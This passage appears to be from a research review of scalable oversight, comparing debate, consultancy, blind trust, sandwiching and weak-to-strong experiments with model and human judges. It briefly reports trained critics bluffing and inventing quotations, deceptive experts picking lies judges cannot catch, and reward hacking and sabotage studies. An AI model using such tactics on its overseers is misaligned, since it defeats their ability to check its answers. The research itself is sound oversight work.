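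The size of the gain depends on the prompt. When the team gave Qwen3.5-35B simpler instructions for judging, it did better with consultancy and about the same with debate, so the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. The team considers the smaller figure more robust. The team did not repeat this check on the puzzles, so those gains could be inflated too.

The paper gives two conditions to explain why debate helped in some pairings but not others. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, but for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic was no better at checking than the judge alone. Second, the judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges often stopped checking once a critic had spoken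 and summarised the disagreement instead.

Both conditions make sense, but five pairings cannot establish them, as the team acknowledges. Both held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so it is unclear whether either would be enough alone. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), published by the same team in June, adds a mathematics task and instead attributes the split to whether the judge is above some threshold of capability. The May paper had rejected raw judge capability as a predictor, but on the code problems a threshold fits the results just as well as the two conditions do. The judge that benefited from debate could solve 65% of the problems alone, and the two that did not could solve 59% and 52%.

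In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94–99% of cases, so the rebuttals added almost nothing. The judges' macro-F1 was also within three points of the critic's, so accepting the critic's opinion outright would have worked about as well. The experiment was closer to a test of a second opinion than of debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, because the critic could agree with the proposer and neither had to defend an answer it would otherwise reject.

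Such gains can be fragile. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako, two members of the team, had reported mostly negative results on coding and reasoning tasks. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did at least as well when they saw only the answers. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to endorse a plausible-sounding argument, and debate made this worse. More recently, in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at checking research code for sabotage.

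### When a rebuttal helps

Extra rounds may matter more for a weaker judge, at least after the debaters have been trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A smaller model judged whether each final answer was correct. Letting the solver reply to the critic gave no advantage when this judge was in its normal state.

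The researchers then turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. Its verdicts now matched the truth most closely when it saw a critique and a rebuttal, less closely with only a critique, and least closely with neither. With the rebuttal, the solver became almost as accurate as it had when training with the normal judge and a critique.

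This is a better test of judge strength than comparing different models, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, because the task and the underlying judge stay the same. But critics who faced the handicapped judge learned to bluff and to invent quotations from the solution, and solvers replied with bold type and capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, for reasons that are not fully understood.

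### Cooperation instead of debate

If a weak judge cannot tell which of two experts is right, the experts could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave very difficult multiple-choice questions to pairs of strong models and kept the 620 cases in which exactly one model was right. In debate, each model defended its answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended. After each exchange, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then read the transcript and chose an answer.

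Judges were right 62.1% of the time with cooperation and 49.2% with debate. They were more accurate with cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, dataset and judge, and eight of those differences were statistically significant.

The researchers also report that cooperation helps weak judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, cooperation led by 6.3 points with the weakest judge and trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. This pattern may not generalize. With the other pair of experts, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, cooperation led by 21.3 points on average, but the researchers left this pair out of the comparison because its judges varied too little in ability.

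Debate's score is poor. One of the two experts was always right, so a judge who picked between them at random would score 50% on average. Judges who read the two experts' independent arguments, with no interaction, scored 57.0%. Unaided judges scored 19.6%, but they had to choose among all the options, so debate's apparent gain over them could come entirely from narrowing the choice to two.

A judge who always believed the stronger expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than cooperation achieved, though a real judge might not know which expert was stronger. When Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each expert was right about half the time, cooperation still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations.

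The judge had almost nothing to do. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge whose behaviour the researchers report, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. It would almost certainly have endorsed a falsehood if both experts had agreed on one. The experiment usefully shows that cooperative experts can often correct each other, but it provides little evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise them. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow their instructions and reason reliably, and argue that fundamentally dishonest models would defeat debate as well. They may be right, but debate at least gives one side a reason to object.

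### Which differences have researchers isolated?

The studies with nothing hidden disagree with one another, as well as with the studies that hid a text. Several differences in design could be responsible, and these studies isolate only some of them:

| Difference | Closest thing to a controlled test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gap or capability gap | Kenton and colleagues used the same models for both, but the tasks changed too | Debate clearly beat the unaided judge only with hidden text |
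| Strength of the judge | Kenton, Janzer and colleagues handicapped one judge on one task | A rebuttal helped only the handicapped judge |
| Human or model judges | *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used the same debaters for both | People improved and most models did not, but they started from different levels |
| Number of rounds | Kenton and colleagues and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed later rounds | No clear effect without training |
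| The judge's instructions | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tried two prompts on two pairings | One pairing's gain halved; the other still showed none |
| Choosing between two answers or checking one | None | Unknown |
| Older or newer models | None | Unknown |

The source of the gap between debaters and judge matters most here, and GPQA comes closest to isolating it because Kenton and colleagues test it both with and without an article hidden from the judge. But the article explains the answer, so adding it strengthens the debaters as well as putting the judge at a disadvantage. A cleaner experiment would hold the debates fixed and give the judge the article in half of the cases.

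The studies also compare debate with different baselines. The gains of 14 to 16 points on code and puzzles are relative to a consultant that argues for its own answer, whereas the disappointing comparisons in 2024 were with a judge that answered alone. This difference may explain some of the disagreement about debate.

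## How much depends on the baseline and on who picks the side?

A method can beat its baseline and still make the judge less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from about 85% to 79.0% after debate and to 76.6% after assigned consultancy. The difference between debate and consultancy was not significant.

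The baseline also affects the size of a gain. In the same study, people who judged debates scored 16 points higher than on their own earlier answers. They finished only 9 points ahead of the people who judged consultancies, because the consultancy group happened to start about 10 points higher.

So "debate helps" can mean quite different things:

| Debate compared with | What a win for debate would show | Results so far |
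|---|---|---|
| An unaided judge | Hearing a debate is better than hearing nothing | Large gains with hidden text in the study by Khan and colleagues; little or none on most other tasks in the study by Kenton and colleagues |
| Assigned consultancy | Two opposed experts are better than one who is wrong half the time | Debate usually wins, with human and model judges |
| Open consultancy | An opponent adds something to the expert's own answer and reasons | Mixed with model judges; hardly tested with people |
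| Trusting the model | The judge adds something to the model's own verdict | Where debate helped in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges scored within three points of the critic alone |
| A judge with full information | Debate can replace reading the evidence | Debate lost with every judge that Kenton and colleagues tested |

Kenton and colleagues write that strong evidence for debate would be if it clearly beat the unaided judge, or even scored as well as a judge who has read the article, but they found neither. Most of the favourable results, including theirs, come from comparing debate with consultancy in which the consultant is assigned a side.

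### Why researchers make the consultant lie half the time

RLHF may teach a model to mislead people, but perhaps only occasionally and in ways that are hard to spot. Michael and colleagues produced this problem deliberately by making the consultant defend a wrong answer in half of the sessions, so that they could measure how well judges cope with dishonest and honest consultants.

Even odds of the consultant being right also make consultancy and debate scores easier to compare. If the consultant were usually right, its choice of answer would itself be a strong clue, which judges don't get in a debate because both answers have a defender.

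The objection to assigned consultancy as a baseline is that debate is almost certain to beat it, because the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer in half of the consultancies, while someone defends the right answer in every debate. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, likens assigned consultancy to a one-round debate with one side removed at random. Kenton and colleagues, who used this baseline, concede that it is probably weak for this reason.

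Julian Michael, lead author of the 2023 study, replied in a comment on Roger's post that assigned consultancy was never meant as a practical way to answer questions. The aim was to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each method, which is easiest when the judge starts with none. Roger accepted that this makes sense for researchers trying to get debate to work, but thinks the comparison should be with the strongest alternative when researchers are asking how best to use an expert they don't trust.

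Comparing debate with assigned consultancy can show that an opponent helps to expose lies, but not that debate improves on what people already do with chatbots. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. But nobody has told that model which answer to defend, and on many questions it is usually right.

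### Letting the expert choose

Roger proposed open consultancy as a tougher baseline. During training, the expert picks an answer and argues for it, and a non-expert estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. That estimate is the expert's reward. After training, the user accepts whichever answer the expert picks.

Open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend, is meant to work even if the expert might be deceptive. Training rewards the expert for being convincing, so if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, even an expert with bad motives should learn to choose the truth. Let c_T be how convincing the expert can make the true answer, and c_F how convincing it can make the false one. If the expert knows both values, open consultancy gives the right answer whenever c_T > c_F.

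Open consultancy can even beat debate when judges are erratic. In one of Roger's toy models, c_T and c_F vary randomly around averages that differ only slightly. If the averages are 0.1 for c_T and −0.1 for c_F, each with a standard deviation of 1, a debate judge who picks the more convincing side is right about 56% of the time. A judge in an assigned consultancy who accepts any argument scoring above zero is right about 54% of the time. But an expert that knows the averages and can't predict the random part earns the most by always defending the truth, so open consultancy is right every time.

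The toy model assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether or not an opponent answers it. Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, objected to this in a comment on the post. A consultant could argue plausibly that √3 is rational, or that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. In a debate, the judge has to choose between the two arguments, and much of the benefit comes from comparing them. If the false answer is more convincing in a consultancy, an expert who can choose a side can lie every time, whereas an expert assigned a side at random will still defend the truth half the time.

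Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable systems, but considered it an open question when and on which tasks this would start to matter. The original post gave a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat debate on QuALITY.

### What happened when experts chose

Kenton and colleagues tested a milder version, in which they prompted the consultant instead of training it and left the final decision to the judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, point out that the term now covers both versions and consider Roger's harder to beat.

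The team reused its existing assigned consultancies instead of running new ones, keeping those in which the consultant had defended the answer it would have given if asked directly. For open debate, it reused the existing debates and labelled whichever debater was defending the model's own answer as the "protagonist". The opponent still had to argue the other side. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions about images.

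In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to side with the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. Such judges score roughly what the consultant would score alone, and training on their verdicts would reward its mistakes as well as its successes. In open debate, judges followed the model's choice less often, and they were much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

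Overall, judges were no more accurate with debate than with open consultancy. On tasks with a hidden article, they were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. This is almost the reverse of the team's result for assigned consultancy, which consistently led to lower accuracy than debate. The two comparisons used the same debates and differed only in which consultancies were selected.

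An expert that chooses its own answer tends to be wrong on the hardest questions, so its errors are harder to catch than those of a consultant randomly assigned to lie. The judges also could not know that the consultant was defending its own choice, and a user who knows that a model is usually right may defer to it even more. When the protagonist was right, its opponent had to argue for a false answer, which may have caused some of the false alarms. Kenton and colleagues suggest trying a version in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may agree.

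### When blind trust scores 90%

If an expert answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 900 right, someone who accepts every answer without reading the arguments will also be right 90% of the time. An oversight method has to do better than that to improve the accuracy of the answers.

Now suppose that, with the help of a debate, a judge accepts 95% of the expert's right answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones. The judge is right about 855 of the first group and 40 of the second, for a total of 895. The judge has caught 40 errors but introduced 45, so blindly trusting the expert is still slightly more accurate.

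More generally, let p be the expert's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects. The judge's accuracy is pa + (1 − p)b, and it exceeds blind trust only if

(1 − p)b > p(1 − a).

When p is 0.9, the judge must catch more than 9% of the wrong answers for every 1% of the right answers it rejects. At the accuracies in the study by Kenton and colleagues, that threshold is about 7% for questions with a hidden article, 5% for other text questions and 2.4% for image questions. This may partly explain why open consultancy had its clearest advantage when the article was hidden.

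The same judge and debate would look much more useful if the experiment assigned the answers. With p at 0.5, blind trust scores 50% and the judge scores 67.5%, so the debate appears to add 17.5 points.

However, p may also fall in practice. If the expert turns deceptive and defends the wrong answer half the time, the judge does gain those 17.5 points over blind trust, provided that its rates stay the same. They probably won't, because a deceptive expert would choose the lies that the judge is worst at catching. If the judge rejects only 10% of them, it scores 52.5%, just 2.5 points above blind trust. The expert could also stay right on 900 questions and lie on the 100 where a lie does the most damage. Blind trust would still score 90%, so the problem wouldn't show up in its accuracy.

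Blind trust is also useless for training because, as Roger notes, a judge who accepts everything gives every answer the same reward, so the expert has no reason to change. A method that is only as accurate as blind trust could still be worth having if it catches errors that training would otherwise reinforce. Researchers therefore need to report a and b separately, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show the trade-off between them.

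### Has any method beaten open consultancy with human judges?

Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. Their own interventions didn't beat it either. The best-known successes with human judges don't qualify because the researchers assigned the answers to be defended. This is true of the 2023 and 2024 experiments on QuALITY, the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which used a much stronger consultant.

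In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims. When a model explained its own verdict and was wrong, people trusted it too much. Explanations for both sides, which amount to a one-turn debate, reduced this problem. But they did not significantly outperform a search engine, so the experiment offers only weak support for debate.

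The study closest to a counterexample is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, in which people checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of unaided people on 80.6%. The researchers then sent people only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was lowest. On these, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the evidence the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

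This clearly beats blind trust. It arguably also beats a form of open consultancy, because when the researchers tested ten kinds of assistance, showing people the AI's verdict and confidence led them to over-rely on the AI. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which 308 people used a chatbot. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

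Jain and colleagues' method would offer little protection against a deceptive model. They measured the AI's confidence by asking it the same question 50 times and counting how often it gave the same answer. A model that lied consistently would look confident, so no person would check its answer. The benefit of showing evidence also disappeared as people got more practice at the task.

A broader study in October 2026 did not reproduce the gain. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, unsafe plans and possible cases of deception. Groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups' mistakes differed enough from Sonnet's that someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

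In practice, assistance mostly made people more likely to agree with the model. Unaided groups were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Groups that chose from a list of Sonnet's three best answers were right on only 20.6% of those items, but did 7.3 points better than unaided groups where Sonnet was right. So a rose and b fell. The same happened when Gemini divided the task into parts and suggested answers to most of them. The team also tested rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. On average, even the best-performing rules were 0.3 points less accurate than using whichever of the two was better overall. The comparison between assisted and unaided groups was not controlled, so differences between the people may explain some of the drop in b, but the drop is probably too large for them to explain all of it.

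The statement by Recchia and colleagues therefore still seems correct if "oversight method" means something like debate. With model judges, there is now evidence to the contrary, since *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports gains over open consultancy on code and puzzles. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains on code, since Elasky and colleagues found that a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate. However, where debate helped, the judges could usually check a critic's objection themselves, whereas people without the relevant skills may have to trust the critic.

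## What do sandwiching studies show about people working with a model?

Sandwiching studies aim to recruit judges who cannot check a critic's objections themselves. Cotra proposed finding ways to help such non-experts supervise a model as well as experts could.

One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French. Researchers first train a model on feedback from people fluent in both languages to set a standard. They then try to match it with people who know only one of the languages and may have only a dictionary for the other. Cotra expected non-experts to need help, such as models that explain technical terms or a way of splitting a large problem among many people.

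The experts must stay out of the training, because nobody will be able to fill their role once models outperform everyone. Cotra endorsed this condition in reply to a comment. Another comment on the post was more pessimistic, and compared the problem to a business owner who doesn't know the law drawing up a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. People have faced this problem for centuries, yet an owner who also knows the law would still usually get a better contract.

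### The inner and outer loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts use an oversight method to align the model until they are convinced that it does the task reliably. Only after that do experts compare the result with a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any method of that type works, how often it fails and how harmful its failures would be.

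The goal is a method that gets the inner loop right on the first attempt, without correction from experts. The non-experts therefore need to reach good answers and also judge correctly when to stop. If they stop because a faulty model has convinced them, the method has failed in the way that would matter most in practice.

The first experiment relaxed this design by keeping the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but not retrain it or look inside it. Bowman and colleagues argue that success under this restriction is nearly as good as success in the full design, because the answers people obtain could later serve as training data. That training step remains untested, and the restriction rules out every method that works by changing the model.

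The second relaxation replaced the experts with an answer key. This is much cheaper, but it limits the experiment to questions with undisputed answers. It also means that nobody measures the proper ceiling, which is how well the model would have done under expert supervision.

Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them discover which strategies worked. This further departure seems at least as important. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it removed one of the main difficulties of scalable oversight, which is recognising without feedback that a method has become reliable enough to use.

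### The 2022 experiment

Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic, now many generations old. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which range from high-school to professional level. The other group had five minutes to answer each QuALITY question about a story, which both the person and the assistant could access. The five people in each group answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

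| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Unaided people, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

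The combined vote gives more weight to confident answers. On average, people with the assistant beat the best model score by about 10 points on both tasks, and beat unaided people by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The largest gain, 36 points, is between the two combined votes on QuALITY.

These are big improvements, but each condition had only 100 questions, so an easy or hard batch could shift a score by several points. The design also requires a model that is more capable than the non-experts. On MMLU, the combined vote of unaided people was as accurate as the best model score, so it is doubtful that the model met this requirement.

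The figures also leave out one person from each group. Working alone, the MMLU participant scored 84% and the QuALITY participant 89%. Bowman and colleagues could not completely rule out cheating, but thought these two were just very good at trivia and speed-reading. Both outscored the model, whereas sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model when working alone.

The exclusions are defensible, but they matter a great deal with groups of five. Including the two people would raise the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. Each of them, alone, did better than the combined vote of the other four people with the assistant's help. Bowman and colleagues concede that removing such people makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant doesn't help. It would be cleaner to test people and fix the definition of a non-expert before the experiment begins.

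Judging by their notes, participants seem to have really supervised the assistant. On QuALITY, they asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation each time so that the assistant could not just repeat itself.

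The participants were still too confident, and an overseer with their record would approve many mistakes without hesitation. On MMLU, 84 of the combined vote's answers had 99% confidence, and 81% of those were right. On QuALITY, 89 answers had 99% confidence, and 88% of those were right.

### Did people supervise the model or defer to it?

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found another possible explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. Provided that the person and the model know different things, this strategy would score higher than either alone, without anyone having to notice when the model was wrong.

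A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose that people know a share k of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. Their unaided score is then k + (1 − k)/4, and a score of 57.2% implies that k is about 0.43. If they accept the assistant's answer to everything else, and it is right 57.2% of the time, they will score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756.

The actual score was 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the assistant does equally well on the questions people can answer and the ones they can't. Questions that are hard for people are probably harder for the model too, so pure deference would probably score lower. But the calculation shows that a gain of 18 points requires very little scrutiny.

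This kind of deference becomes less useful as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same people would add only about two points to its score, and they would add nothing if it could already answer every question they could.

The transcripts provide indirect evidence. On MMLU, people wrote an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before an incorrect one. They were most accurate when they did not consult the assistant. When Bowman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy in either experiment.

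Another possible explanation for these numbers is that hard questions prompt longer conversations. People have little reason to ask anything when they already know the answer, but they keep asking when they are stuck and often still get it wrong. Hard questions could therefore have the lowest scores even if the conversation helps a lot. Recchia and colleagues compare message counts without adjusting for question difficulty, so they can't separate this explanation from their own. A better test would randomly limit how many messages people can send.

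The contrast with QuALITY is also inconclusive. Recchia and colleagues argue that people could not have answered from their own knowledge there, because nobody could finish the story in five minutes. Yet unaided people scored 49%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have found some answers themselves. The calculation above gives 72% for QuALITY, and people achieved 77%. The extra five points might reflect the habit of checking quotations, but with 100 questions they might also be chance. The time limit may also have hidden any tendency for hard questions to produce longer conversations.

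### When people know less than the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments with two-option questions whose answers people would rarely know. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, a constructed language that hardly anyone speaks.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants received tips based on the strategies that had seemed to work in 2022. Half of them also saw a one-turn debate in which the model argued for both answers.

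Before talking to the model, people were right 55% of the time. Afterwards, those who had not seen the two-sided arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. Those who had seen them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

Separating the cases where the model's original answer was wrong from those where it was right gives a more encouraging result than the overall scores. When the answer was wrong, people who had seen both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not, and there was no clear loss of accuracy when it was right. This finding was exploratory, so it needs repeating. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues gives some reason for caution, because in that study a debate neither helped people when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. Those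 participants may have ignored the debate.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, people noticed that the model contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both. Working out the answer in these ways is closer to genuine oversight than deferring to the model is, but it depends on the model being inconsistent.

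The main experiment, which the team preregistered, gave people more time and better tools. It involved 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they:

1. estimated the probability that each option was correct;
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right most of the time but not always, and revised their estimate;
3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

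Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%. Scores varied so little between participants that the research questions are unlikely to have raised them by more than about a point.

Experts examined the research questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those who received the research questions did slightly worse than those who did not (72% versus 74%). The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who had revised instructions and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

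### Confirmation bias

Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants often checked some of GPT-4's claims, found nothing that contradicted them, and took this as support for its conclusion. One participant who reached a wrong answer wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

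Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts 75% sure that the model is right and finds no problem should become about 83% sure, and will sometimes be mistaken. But they should lose all confidence in the wrong answers that the research exposes, so their average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%.

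In the experiment, people's average confidence in the wrong answers rose, so they were probably reading too much into weak evidence. There were only 12 wrong answers, so these questions may also have been unusually misleading. People had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

Seeing GPT-4's answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. In a small comparison group, ten people answered the same questions with a search engine and no help from AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. This comparison cannot establish the effect, because the group was small and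 the team did not assign people to it at random.

The group's results also cast doubt on the capability gap. If ordinary people with a search engine can match GPT-4, the model was hardly more capable than they were. The two best researchers also would not count as non-experts under the rule Bowman and colleagues applied in 2022.

Recchia and colleagues tested only simple kinds of help on questions with two options, not multi-turn debate, and they think the bias might be weaker with expert judges or better oversight methods. Their results are still a warning for any method in which the judge knows or can guess the model's answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same danger, that people who receive a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of involving them.

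### Are these results typical?

The disappointing results are close to what researchers usually find when people make decisions with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

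People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from the same series of experiments illustrate this. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, almost the same figures as in Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment. In the other, people identified birds. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

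This is bad news for scalable oversight, which is about the case where the AI is better. But in the 2022 QuALITY result, the model outperformed unaided people and the combination still beat both. And most of the pooled experiments were not trying to design a good oversight method. More than 95% of the AI systems in them only gave advice to a person who made the final decision, and many were much less flexible than a chatbot.

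Feedback might explain part of the difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same research and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers as they went along. When the AI explained its advice, people working with it tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone if they received this feedback (g = 0.30), and to fall short if they didn't (g = −0.31). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

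Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study received feedback and did unusually well. However, their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. They may have learned what they needed in the first few questions, or the feedback may not have mattered much. If it did matter, the result is less relevant to real oversight, where nobody has the answers needed to give feedback. Bowman and colleagues proposed a sensible compromise for later experiments, letting people practise on a different task from the one being tested.

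### A sandwich made mostly of models

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies the sandwiching design to a task without a single right answer. The users want a website but can't write a professional specification for it. The system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and asks users to choose between options or rank them, though they can also say that they don't know or don't care. It updates the tree after each set of answers and finally writes the specification.

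The researchers wrote specifications for 37 test cases based on real websites, and treated each one as what the user truly wanted. The score is the share of its requirements that appear in the document the system produces:

| Model that writes the document | No conversation | Free-form chat | Guided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
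| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise a 54% improvement, which is Gemini's gain from guided questions over free-form chat. But with Gemini, free-form chat scored worse than no conversation. Compared with no conversation, guided questions improved the score by 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude. The researchers also used feedback from these exchanges to train the system, which the 2022 experiment did not do.

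The study's findings are harder to apply to people because most of the "users" were a language model, DeepSeek-R1, playing a non-expert. Another model took the expert's place and scored the documents, although the study did include some human users and judges. The simulated user had also read the target specification, so it always had a preference to express when the system asked. The scores therefore measure how well guided questions draw out wishes that a user already has. They provide little evidence about whether a real non-expert would notice that the finished document was wrong.

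## What changes when the strong model is trained on the weak supervision?

The 2022 sandwiching experiment kept its model fixed, and most debate experiments only prompt theirs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* assesses the judge's verdicts as possible training rewards but does not train a model on them. However, debate theory concerns trained debaters, which may behave very differently from prompted ones.

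In their 2026 mathematics debates, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but they rewarded it for persuading the judge to reject them. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training, when it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. A study that only prompted the critic, without training it, would have missed this change.

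Training also changes what researchers need to measure. Kenton and colleagues use only the solver's first answer after training, so the test is whether that answer improves. The judge's accuracy matters only because it affects the rewards.

Weak-to-strong studies do test the trained model, but they usually leave out the arguments, so the strong model never has to persuade anyone.

### The 2023 experiments

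Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, set up each of their experiments in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to make the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, and the researchers kept its mistakes.
3. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score served as the ceiling.

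The models were all from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

Training rewards the student for giving the same answers as its supervisor, so it isn't obvious that the student should outperform it. With unlimited labels and enough training, the student should learn to copy the supervisor perfectly, including the mistakes. But a large pretrained model may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task the researchers want, and even flawed labels might do that.

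To measure how far the student surpasses its supervisor, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling.

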